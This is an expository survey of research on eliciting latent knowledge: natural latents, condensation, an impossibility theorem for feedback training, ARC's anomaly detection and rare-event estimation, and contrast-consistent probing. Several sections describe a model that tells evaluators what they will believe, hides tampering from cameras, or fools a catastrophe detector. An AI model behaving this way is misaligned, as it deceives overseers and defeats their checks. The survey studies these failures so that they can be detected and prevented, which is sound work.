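Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings almost completely before they hear it. Different neural networks also seem to arrive at similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell think such convergence is largely the default, and look for conditions that guarantee it.

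Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Their models give the same probability to every combination of the two but may explain them with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent variable fixes the value of hers, whichever one Bob uses. Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation** means that the latent variable accounts for everything the observables have in common, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
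- **Redundancy** means that either observable is enough to work out the latent variable, so that H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0. Here H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X.

A natural latent meets both conditions. For example, temperature is a natural latent for a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion barely help predict the details of a distant one.

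The main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which makes it natural.

A small data set from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example of a natural latent. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Further coin flips then pick each of three words, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Let X₁ and X₂ be the first two words, and let Alice's latent variable be the topic. The topic is a natural latent because either word reveals it and, once it is known, neither word gives any information about the other.

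Bob may think in quite different terms, but Bob's latent variable must also make the two words independent. Suppose that one of its values left the topic open, with a 90 per cent chance of animals. Independence would then require the two words to come from different topics in

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent

of such cases. The data never mix topics. So Bob's latent variable must settle the topic every time, even if Bob has no word for it.

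The condition is also necessary. Bob can use the first word, X₁, as his latent variable, because X₁ is fixed once it is known and so cannot vary with X₂. Alice's latent variable must then be a function of the first word. Bob could also use the second word, so hers must be a function of that word too, which is what redundancy means.

The theorem also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two batches are independent given the bias, and the majority is nearly always the same in both unless the bias is close to one half. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's majority. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits on average.

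If the diamond's location is a natural latent for the vault's owners, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of the latent variables of any predictor that meets the theorem's assumptions, however strange those variables are. A reporter would therefore have something to translate. But the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function can be, so the direct translator can still be larger and slower than the human simulator. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the function. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

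The vault example also shows a weakness in the redundancy condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X₁ and X₂ are the pictures from two cameras. Half the time, the pedestal is empty and both cameras show it empty. The other half of the time, both show a diamond, but in one in 100 of those cases a thief has taken the diamond and fed the same fake picture to both cameras. Either picture then leaves only 0.04 bits of uncertainty, on average, about where the diamond is, so the location is very nearly a natural latent and the approximate theorem applies. But a predictor whose latent variable records only what is on the screens accounts perfectly for the two pictures. It satisfies the theorem's bound while recording none of the thefts, because a small average error can consist entirely of the cases the owners care about.

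Another weak point is the assumption that the models agree. The owners want a predictor because it forecasts the results of complicated actions better than they do, so their probabilities will differ from the predictor's on exactly those actions. A network's activations also may not divide into latent variables that explain the observables. Christiano and colleagues were reluctant to assume such a tidy world model. Some observables also have no natural latent, since an exact one exists only where two things are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either.

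### Condensation

Natural latents concern a single variable that shows up in every observation. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) covers many variables, each tied to the observations it is about. Abram Demski explains in a review, *Condensation*, that Claude Shannon's information theory studies how best to encode information when all of it must be encoded. Eisenstat's theory also counts how much of the encoding is needed to answer questions about part of the information. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski compares the two theories to physical processes. Compression mashes all the information together, whereas condensation sorts it into droplets, and answering a typical question takes only a few of them.

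In Kirchner's simplified account, a representation is a list of latent variables, each with a scope, which is the set of observations it is about. The latent variables whose scope includes an observation must be enough to reconstruct it. Answering a question about a set of observations means reading every latent variable whose scope overlaps that set. The number of bits read can never be lower than the information in those observations. A perfect condensation achieves that minimum for every question.

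Kirchner compares three representations of the topic data, where each word holds two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice of word within it. One representation stores only the raw words. Another files the topic under all three words and adds one bit for each word. The last files the topic under words 2 and 3 only, so word 1 needs its own copy. The costs in bits are:

| Question about | Least possible | Raw words | Topic under all three words | Topic under words 2 and 3 |
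|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the representation that stores the topic once, under all three words, reaches the minimum for every question. The others exceed it by one bit whenever a question requires reading the topic twice.

Eisenstat's main result, the objectivity theorem, implies that two perfect condensations of the same data agree. For any scope, the latent variables at that scope and at every larger scope containing it in either condensation determine the corresponding variables in the other. Anyone who condenses the topic data perfectly therefore finds a single bit shared by all three words, and that bit is the topic. The theorem also limits how far two good but imperfect condensations can differ.

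A reporter could use this to match concepts by scope, without relying on labels from people whom a robber can fool. But the predictor and the human would both have to describe the same observations almost as efficiently as possible, and only some kinds of data allow it. The follow-up post *Research directions in condensation* works through an example with a bag of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice. Each die's bias can be recovered as a separate concept if the die affects enough observations and no two dice affect nearly the same ones.

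The theory is harder to apply to ordinary scenes. In a picture of a tree, one latent variable might give the tree's rough position and another the shape of a branch. Ideally, one could recover the tree from any good sample of points, including samples that miss the branch, but this works only if the tree is much larger than the branch. The post mentions reasons to think that the colours at different points of a visual scene often won't have a condensation that satisfies the theory's strong conditions. Camera footage is data of this kind, so the vault is a poor candidate for the theory.

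A weaker match may still be available. In the post's example, two people summarise a random walk, a path that moves up or down by chance at each step, by recording its height at different moments. Their variables don't correspond one to one, but each of one person's variables can be estimated from a few of the other's. A reporter could use this kind of match, but the translation would be more complicated.

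The features inside a trained network are not labeled with their scopes. Kirchner trained a small language model on the topic data, and a probe recovered the topic from its activations with perfect accuracy. The direction the probe found did not indicate which words the topic was about, so Kirchner measured which words it correlated with. On real text, Kirchner compared two ways of breaking the activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, into features. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation with a few features out of a large set, and principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activations vary most.

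On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder's features condensed the text better than principal components, which beat random directions. The order reversed when the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first. The autoencoder had separate features for individual words, so four features covered only a few of the 50, while each of four principal components made a rough split of the whole list. A reporter would need two good representations to capture the same concepts, but Kirchner did not test whether they do.

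*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves a more direct result about language models. If hidden concepts generate the text, a model that has learned to predict the next word represents them as a linear mixture of their log-probabilities given the text so far. A probe could then serve as the reporter. The theorem requires the possible next words to be varied enough to tell the concepts apart, and the text to leave almost no doubt about the concepts. A predictor that assigns tampering a probability of 95 per cent still has 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The theorem also concerns only the concepts that generated the data. Part of the problem of ontology identification is finding out whether human concepts are among them.

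### What a solution would imply

In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Flint and colleagues (2022) supposed that someone had a general method for ontology identification and asked what else it could do. The method takes a predictor and a set of correctly labeled easy cases, and returns a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may wrongly answer no. It also answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. Without the second guarantee, a reporter that answered no to every case outside the easy set would satisfy the definition.

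Because every yes is correct, engineers can add each new yes case to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. A method that goes slightly beyond human judgement can therefore eventually cover every case, provided it can always be repeated. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, people can label 600 of them, and the right answer is yes in 150 of the other 400. If each round adds at least one of those 150 cases, the reporters together will answer everything correctly after at most 150 rounds, because the right answer for every remaining case is then no.

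Repeating the process requires a suitable predictor each time. Flint and colleagues assume that some simple function of the predictor's intermediate results gives a reporter with both guarantees, but they have no theory of which training tasks produce such a predictor. A predictor that looked up its forecasts in a giant table would not qualify. They also did not prove that the process always reaches its end point.

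They find the conclusion suspicious, because how people extend a concept to unfamiliar cases often depends on what they want from it. For example, at a paragliding event that distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots, a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have adjusted their categories in several ways, and they chose according to their goals.

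A reply to a reader adds the case of surgery that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and starves. Nobody would mind if the vault did the same to the diamond. To know when to stop extending "healthy" to new cases, a reporter would seemingly need to know what people value about dogs. The training data contain only answers to objective questions, so it is unclear where that knowledge would come from. Flint and colleagues hoped to turn this puzzle into a proof that the method is impossible, but did not find one.

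Several readers thought the puzzle came from the choice of cases. The argument begins with questions that have an objective answer in every case considered. If the mirror-image dog is ambiguous, it should be excluded, and including it makes the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists much harder to believe. One reader added that a reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could still look for futures in which the diamond is clearly safe.

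This reply works well for the diamond and fits the narrow questions that Christiano and colleagues ask, but it is less reassuring about the dog. Someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous about a dog with healthy organs, so they would not know to exclude the case. Asking whether the dog could eat would expose the problem, but someone would have to think of that question.

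A reader of *Implications of automated ontology identification* thought the argument didn't need the repeated rounds, since extrapolation cannot create information. If a reporter has exactly the same labels and other information in two worlds where the right answer to one hard case differs, and it must never wrongly say yes, it has to say no in both. It can do better only if it has access to something that differs between the two worlds, which in the vault example would have to be the predictor's own computation.

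## Theory that grew out of the problem

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem that is a counterpart to the argument that a reporter needs more than its labels. The theorem concerns training in general and rules out a large family of solutions to ELK. To state it, they used causal influence diagrams to define precisely ideas that the 2021 report had left informal.

### A proof about training on feedback

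A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node. Circles stand for chance events, as in an ordinary Bayes net. Squares stand for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for the utility, the score that training rewards. An arrow from a node into a decision means that the agent has that node's information when it decides.

The example is a system that answers questions about the weather from written reports. Three circles, M₁, M₂ and M₃, stand for the temperature, rainfall and wind speed in a report, and another, Q, stands for the question. All four have arrows to a square, D, which stands for the system's answer. The utility U is 1 if the answer matches the measurement asked for, and 0 otherwise. A fifth circle, Y, stands for whether the sun was shining. It has arrows to the measurements, because sunshine affects them, but none to D or U, because it isn't in the reports.

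A variable can be observable for one party and latent for another, but sunshine is latent for both the system and its developers. The system can guess it from the temperature and rainfall, but the developers can't reward a correct guess directly, since a reward can depend only on what they observe.

A training strategy has three parts: a utility function of the variables the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial system and the data into a trained one. The developers can collect data only under some of the conditions the system might meet. A change in conditions alters the probabilities at some nodes. For instance, the temperature might average 20°C instead of 10°C in reports from a hotter country.

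An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected utility under every such change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind", and the developers check answers against a different station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the jam stops repeating the gauge's reading and bases its answers on the other measurements, or on how windy the place usually is.

An honest answer reports the agent's best guess, so it can be false. A football referee who follows a linesman's mistaken call is honest but wrong, and so is one who overrules accurate linesmen because he wrongly believes that someone bribed them. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the best guesses of an agent with enough information and ability are always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers who could always recognise a true answer could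 therefore train such an agent to be honest by rewarding true answers.

Mistaken labels favour the evaluation simulator only if the agent can predict the mistakes. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and mislabels 10 per cent of them at random. An agent that is sure a piece of code is faulty still does best by saying so, because the engineer will agree 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose that the engineer regularly overlooks one kind of bug and passes 80 per cent of the code that contains it. Answering "faulty" then earns an average of 0.2 and answering "correct" earns 0.8, so the highest-scoring agent says what the engineer will think. (The numbers are invented.)

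The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who errs only outside training. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two utility functions. U rewards the answer that is most probably true, and Ũ rewards the answer the evaluator would give.
2. The evaluator is right under every training condition, so the same policies are best for U and for Ũ throughout training.
3. Under at least one other condition the evaluator is wrong. The best policy for U then gives the true answer, and the best policy for Ũ gives the evaluator's.
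4. Consider an agent that does as well as possible by Ũ under every condition. By step 2, it also does as well as possible by U throughout training. If the training strategy may output any agent that does so, it may output this one, which will call code correct when it contains a bug too subtle for the engineer.

The theorem applies to strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. The proof is short because that assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem gives no probability that training will find the dishonest agent, so it doesn't show that the baseline strategy would fail in practice.

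Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as ruling out every strategy that relies on feedback, depends only on the agent's behaviour and is certain to produce an honest agent. The formal theorem is somewhat narrower, because it assumes that the training objective is the evaluator's best guess. The consistency checks from the builder's game also use only behaviour, but they compare answers to questions nobody can grade, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour one agent over another because of how the agents compute their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, research on reading a network's internal workings, to provide feedback during training.

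They assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. The vault's owners can't rely on this assumption, which removes the problem of ontology identification entirely. But it makes the impossibility result more significant, because the wrong agent can emerge even when nothing needs translating.

Economists' methods for getting people to reveal what they know don't help much. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object. But a solution to ELK has to produce a system that stays honest in use, when it gets no reward for any particular answer.

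### Whether the diamond is on the screen for the usual reason

ARC had been trying to use the model's internals since 2022. It started from the idea that had most excited Christiano, Cotra and Xu in 2021, which was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. An honest reporter's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the vault is, while a human simulator's answers are consistent because a person's beliefs are. The two sets of answers may look equally consistent, so only the reason for the consistency distinguishes them.

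We can ask the same question about the camera picture without any reporter, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. In the training data the predictor nearly always forecasts a diamond on the screen, and something in its computation accounts for this. In human terms, the diamond is on the pedestal, light from it reaches the lens, and the camera transmits the picture. Suppose an algorithm could extract this explanation in whatever terms the predictor uses. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation still accounts for the forecast. If the plan replaces the live picture with a recording, the part of the computation that tracks the real diamond no longer affects the predicted picture. The algorithm reports an anomaly and the owners reject the plan.

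The method would avoid both ontology identification and the need for labels on hard cases, because nobody has to find the diamond among the predictor's concepts. The impossibility theorem would not apply to it either, because it depends on how the predictor reaches its forecast. But it needs an exact definition of an explanation and of how far a new case may depart from one. If the owners replace a light bulb, for example, the picture of the diamond has a slightly different cause from before, and an algorithm that raised the alarm at every such change would be useless.

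These gaps remain. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, the ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it." Winer cannot explain how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are more optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why networks do well at all.

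### Estimates that an argument can change

An explanation of a large network could hardly be a proof, since proofs about even small programs are often very long. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studied a looser kind of reasoning, the heuristic argument, which supports an estimate without proving it and can be overturned by a better argument. Many such arguments start by presuming independence.

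Suppose the vault has two cameras and each shows an empty pedestal on 10 per cent of days. If nothing else is known, the estimate for both showing it on the same day is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent.

Then someone points out that both cameras face the same pedestal, which is empty only when the diamond is away for cleaning. Because the two events have a shared cause and always happen together, the estimate rises to 10 per cent. The first estimate was reasonable given the information it used. The shared cause also explains why the cameras agree, which is the kind of explanation anomaly detection needs. If a plan makes the cameras agree by feeding both the same recording, the pedestal no longer explains the agreement.

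Mathematicians reason like this about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about 0.52 per cent of the time. But all large primes are odd, and n + 2 is odd whenever n is, which doubles the estimate to 1.05 per cent. If n is not a multiple of 3, then n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time, instead of the usual third, which lowers the estimate to 0.79 per cent. Making the same correction for every other prime gives about 0.69 per cent. Anyone can check the reason for each step, but none of the steps proves anything about how many twin primes there are.

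Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted an algorithm that would do this for any quantity. A heuristic estimator G takes a mathematical quantity X and an argument π and returns an estimate, G(X | π). In the camera example, G is 1 per cent with no argument and 10 per cent once π mentions the pedestal. They list coherence conditions that any estimator should satisfy, and describe a simple version that is inadequate. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the arguments that people find valid without also accepting spurious ones. If an estimator accepted every plausible reason, someone could get any number from it by choosing which reasons to mention.

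Nobody has solved this problem in general. David Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, points out that mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without creating a formal language for them, and that creating one would be revolutionary. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. By then ARC had put the general project aside to focus on neural networks.

### The no-coincidence principle

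Heuristic arguments can explain a network's behaviour only if an explanation exists. ARC's assumption that one does is called the no-coincidence principle. Matolcsi describes it roughly as the claim that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement itself, if the explanation is written in the right formal language.

Winer's examples include a random reversible circuit, one whose input can always be recovered from its output. A reversible circuit on N bits shuffles the 2ᴺ possible inputs into some order. If every order were equally likely, a four-bit circuit would leave all 16 inputs unchanged with probability 1 in 16!, or about 1 in 21 trillion. Anyone who finds a large circuit that leaves every input unchanged will assume there is a reason, for example that its second half undoes its first half. The principle extends this assumption to cases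 where nobody has yet found the reason.

To make the principle testable, ARC stated a computational version. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, adapted it to neural networks. Let P be a property that a random network would have only by an extraordinary coincidence. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking algorithm V that takes a network C and a piece of advice π, and that:

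- for every network C that has the property P, some advice π of reasonable length makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random networks, no advice makes V accept.

The first condition means every real coincidence has a short explanation that V can check. The second prevents V from accepting everything. V may wrongly accept a few networks that lack the property, so the advice doesn't have to be a proof.

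ARC's version of the conjecture used random reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson think neural networks are closer to what people care about in practice. They show that very wide random networks behave like random functions if the activation function, the simple non-linear step applied to each number in a layer, averages zero on normally distributed inputs. But the width may need to be exponentially large for the outputs to be as independent as those of a random circuit. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

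One difficult case for the principle is the Hadamard conjecture. It says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Matolcsi reports that mathematicians overwhelmingly believed the conjecture, but that ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it. This more or less committed ARC to the view that the conjecture was either false or had a simple explanation nobody had found, which Matolcsi calls "an awkward thing to be a foundation belief in an alignment agenda."

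Cryptography raises a different worry, that an explanation may exist but be impossible to recover from the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does, given any realistic amount of computing power. If a network's parameters were scrambled this way, studying them would be no better than studying its behaviour, and the owners would be left with methods that the impossibility theorem rules out. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. Winer suspects that this plan is connected to a second idea, describing a network by a short program that would produce it, but does not yet understand how.

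### Rare events

A good explanation should also help to predict behaviour that testing would miss. Let M be a model, x an input drawn from a distribution D, and C a check that returns 1 if the output is of some bad kind. *Low probability estimation* is the problem of finding

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

when this number is very small. The usual method is to run the model on n random inputs and count. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains, once the probability is well below 1/n the count is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses. A million tests will miss this 99.9 per cent of the time, but a model that people use a billion times a day will do it about once a day.

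That paper studied a small, exact version of the problem, in which C checks whether a language model's top choice for the next word (or part of a word) is a particular one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continued the work on probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Its method still depends on sampling, but it breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Suppose one input in ten gives the target word a fairly high score, one in ten of those gives it a higher score, and so on. Nine such steps reach a probability of one in a billion, and each step might take a thousand runs to estimate, whereas sampling the event directly would take billions. The paper also proposes a new way of scoring estimates, because underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates can waste effort on false alarms.

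ARC wants to use the structure of the model instead of sampling. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman imagines a catastrophe detector built from several AI systems that carefully investigate each output. Engineers would search for inputs that make a catastrophe more likely while training the model to make it less likely. But a model cleverer than the detector could fool it, as the vault's cameras can be fooled. Even with a perfect detector, sampling would be far too slow to measure rare catastrophes.

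Neyman's example addresses the slowness. Suppose that someone who understands the detector sees that it returns 1 only when three separate conditions hold, and that someone who understands the model sees that these conditions are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, a catastrophe has a probability of

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring this probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. If the conditions are not independent, the estimate from separate measurements could be off by a factor of up to a trillion, so its accuracy depends on whether the explanation is complete.

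### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC gave itself a standard for judging such methods, the matching sampling principle. Let θ be a network's parameters. For any kind of network there should be an estimator G and, for each θ, an explanation π that is not much longer than θ. Given these, G should estimate the network's average output as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. If ε² is one divided by the number of samples, the requirement is

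E[(G − true average)²] ≤ ε² · E[variance of the output].

Both expectations run over many different questions about the same network. Without that condition, π could simply contain the answer to a single question.

G must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, G may never assume that a network behaves the same way on inputs G hasn't checked as on those it has. Suppose a network takes 20 bits of input, G's default estimate of the average output is zero, and G checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the checks change its estimate only for those 100 inputs. This answer may be very wrong, but ARC believes that if the network does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why, and G will return the right answer when given that explanation. The requirement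 is meant for models that behave well when tested and badly elsewhere.

In another example, a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to show that the average isn't 50 per cent. If π includes the claim that only the first ten bits affect the output, G can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and compute the exact average.

ARC also wants to find the explanation during training, in about the time the training takes. This would roughly double the computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. It is also about the limit in the original problem statement.

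ARC first met the standard on problems with no learned structure. Its researchers found methods that match sampling for estimating the volume where random half-spaces overlap, and for some related problems about random logical formulas and matrices. Then they turned to random neural networks. A single unit in such a network might receive a normally distributed input z, with mean 0 and variance 1, and apply the ReLU function, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

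In a deep network, the inputs to later layers are no longer normally distributed, so the calculation needs more detail. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track each layer's cumulants, which are summary statistics. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from the normal one. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before until it reaches the output, without running any inputs through the network.

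For networks of a fixed depth and large width n, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested ReLU networks 256 units wide. They measured the error for a given amount of arithmetic:

| Hidden layers | Result against random sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
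| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger error than sampling in the most detailed version |

The advantage was greater for rare events. With a computing budget equivalent to about 5,695 samples, sampling becomes worse than guessing zero at probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and it outperformed every other method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

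These results concern networks with random parameters and normally distributed inputs, so the networks contain no learned knowledge. Wu and colleagues did use the method to train a small network to copy another network with random parameters. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. They expect the method to fail partway through a longer training run, because the guarantees hold only for random parameters.

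ARC is betting that it can start from random networks and then adapt the method at each step of training. In 2026 it opened a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to find better algorithms for random networks, because its own algorithms break down as the networks get deeper. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and closed on 17 October 2026.

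ELK begins with the step from random to trained networks, since only a trained network has knowledge to elicit. By late 2025, ARC had made one serious attempt at this step and had a partial solution. It studied a network with two layers of parameters and a very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of parameters was trained. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into useful advice, and that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag."

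### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi left ARC because he had come to doubt the agenda, and ARC supported him in writing up his reasons. In a notice on its website, ARC recommends his three posts to readers interested in the objections. While at ARC, he had volunteered to explain the agenda in public, but he could never describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu. He warns that he may still misrepresent it.

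He worries most about what he calls empirical regularities. If someone types "Barack", a language model continues with "Obama". The explanation lies in American history and can't be found inside the model, so an explanation of the model has to take such facts as given. But then someone could also take it as given that the model behaves nicely whenever it is asked to, and that explanation wouldn't show whether the model is deceiving people.

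ARC's plan in 2025 was to search for explanations on a limited budget, explaining the most important things first. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define importance correctly. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards good explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't know, and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive its owners. Limiting the search to what the model understands would require defining what a model understands, which is close to the question the 2021 report left open.

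Another objection concerns explanations in terms of goals. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent employees are paid to put it there, without knowing where the employees bought it. An explanation of the vault will need similar steps, since the vault's actions affect people and perhaps other AI systems. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains an honest forecast and a faked one equally well. Matolcsi never learned which explanations of this kind ARC would accept.

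He also notes that if the explanation has to grow alongside the network from the first step of training, ARC cannot work with a model that a company trained years ago and keeps adapting. As far as he knew, ARC accepted that this might be fatal unless the company would train a new model from scratch.

A colleague still at ARC replied that the best case for the research rested on a more modest goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks, which would probably be useful for something even if the full plan failed. The colleague was most worried by false alarms in anomaly detection, by small probabilities getting lost in the error of an estimate, and by empirical regularities. After further discussion, the colleague agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about learns from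 real data.

In 2026 someone who had returned to ARC, presumably Christiano, wrote a longer reply on the same page. In 2025 ARC expected to treat some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing the games. ARC now treats only facts about the outside world as empirical regularities.

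To separate these from facts about the model, ARC would prefer the simplest facts that account for the data. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to state, while "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not start from it. The budget problem also changes, because the explanation now describes only the structure that training put into the network, and the estimator handles unimportant details by spending more time on a question when someone asks it.

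The reply answers the objection about budgets better than the one about goals. The writer concedes that a vault that builds another AI system will be unsure whether the new one is aligned, and that ARC can offer the vault only the techniques it offers human researchers. The rest of the reply gives a clearer plan, but nobody has yet carried it out on a trained network of any complexity. The writer also accepts that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

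Another critic, Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC and often criticised its approach, wrote *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* in April 2025 as a "nuanced" admission that he had been wrong. Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of success at about zero, and reported that people at ARC usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent. He still thought a useful technique might well come out of the work.

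Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives a similar figure, putting the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. If ARC is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will know within six to twelve months.

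## Experiments on what language models know but do not say

Since 2022, while ARC has worked on its theory, other researchers have been building reporters for existing language models. The problem is about facts that overseers can't check, but researchers need to know the right answers to test whether a reporter works. So they plant a fact in a model, or choose questions whose answers they can look up, and then withhold the answers from whatever acts as the overseer.

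### Consistency in place of labels

Labels contain the mistakes of the people who write them, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to give answers that are consistent with one another. They expected few features of a network's activations other than truth to meet this requirement.

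CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, which ends in "Yes", and x⁻, which ends in "No". A language model processes both texts. The probe reads the activations φ at the end of each and outputs the probability that the text is true,

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b).

Here θ and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The two sets of activations also differ simply because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and do the same for the "No" activations. Training then minimises the average over all questions of

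[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The term in square brackets is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answers 0.5 also makes this term zero but gives no information, so the other term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. That probe has a loss of 0.25, while a probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

The language model is the predictor here, the probe is the reporter, and the overseer cannot see which answers are right. Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions on subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. The probes answered 71.2 per cent correctly on average, compared with 67.2 per cent when the researchers asked the models directly and 83.7 per cent for probes trained on correct labels. These averages leave out one model that had already trained on most of the questions.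 The loss does not determine which of two opposite answers means "true", so the researchers scored each probe by whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* includes a test close to ELK, in which several wrongly answered questions come before the real one, because language models tend to continue a pattern. Most of the models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe on the same model scored 82.1 per cent without the wrong answers and 83.8 per cent with them. Probes also transferred from one subject to unrelated ones, but the paper did not test transfer from easy questions to hard ones.

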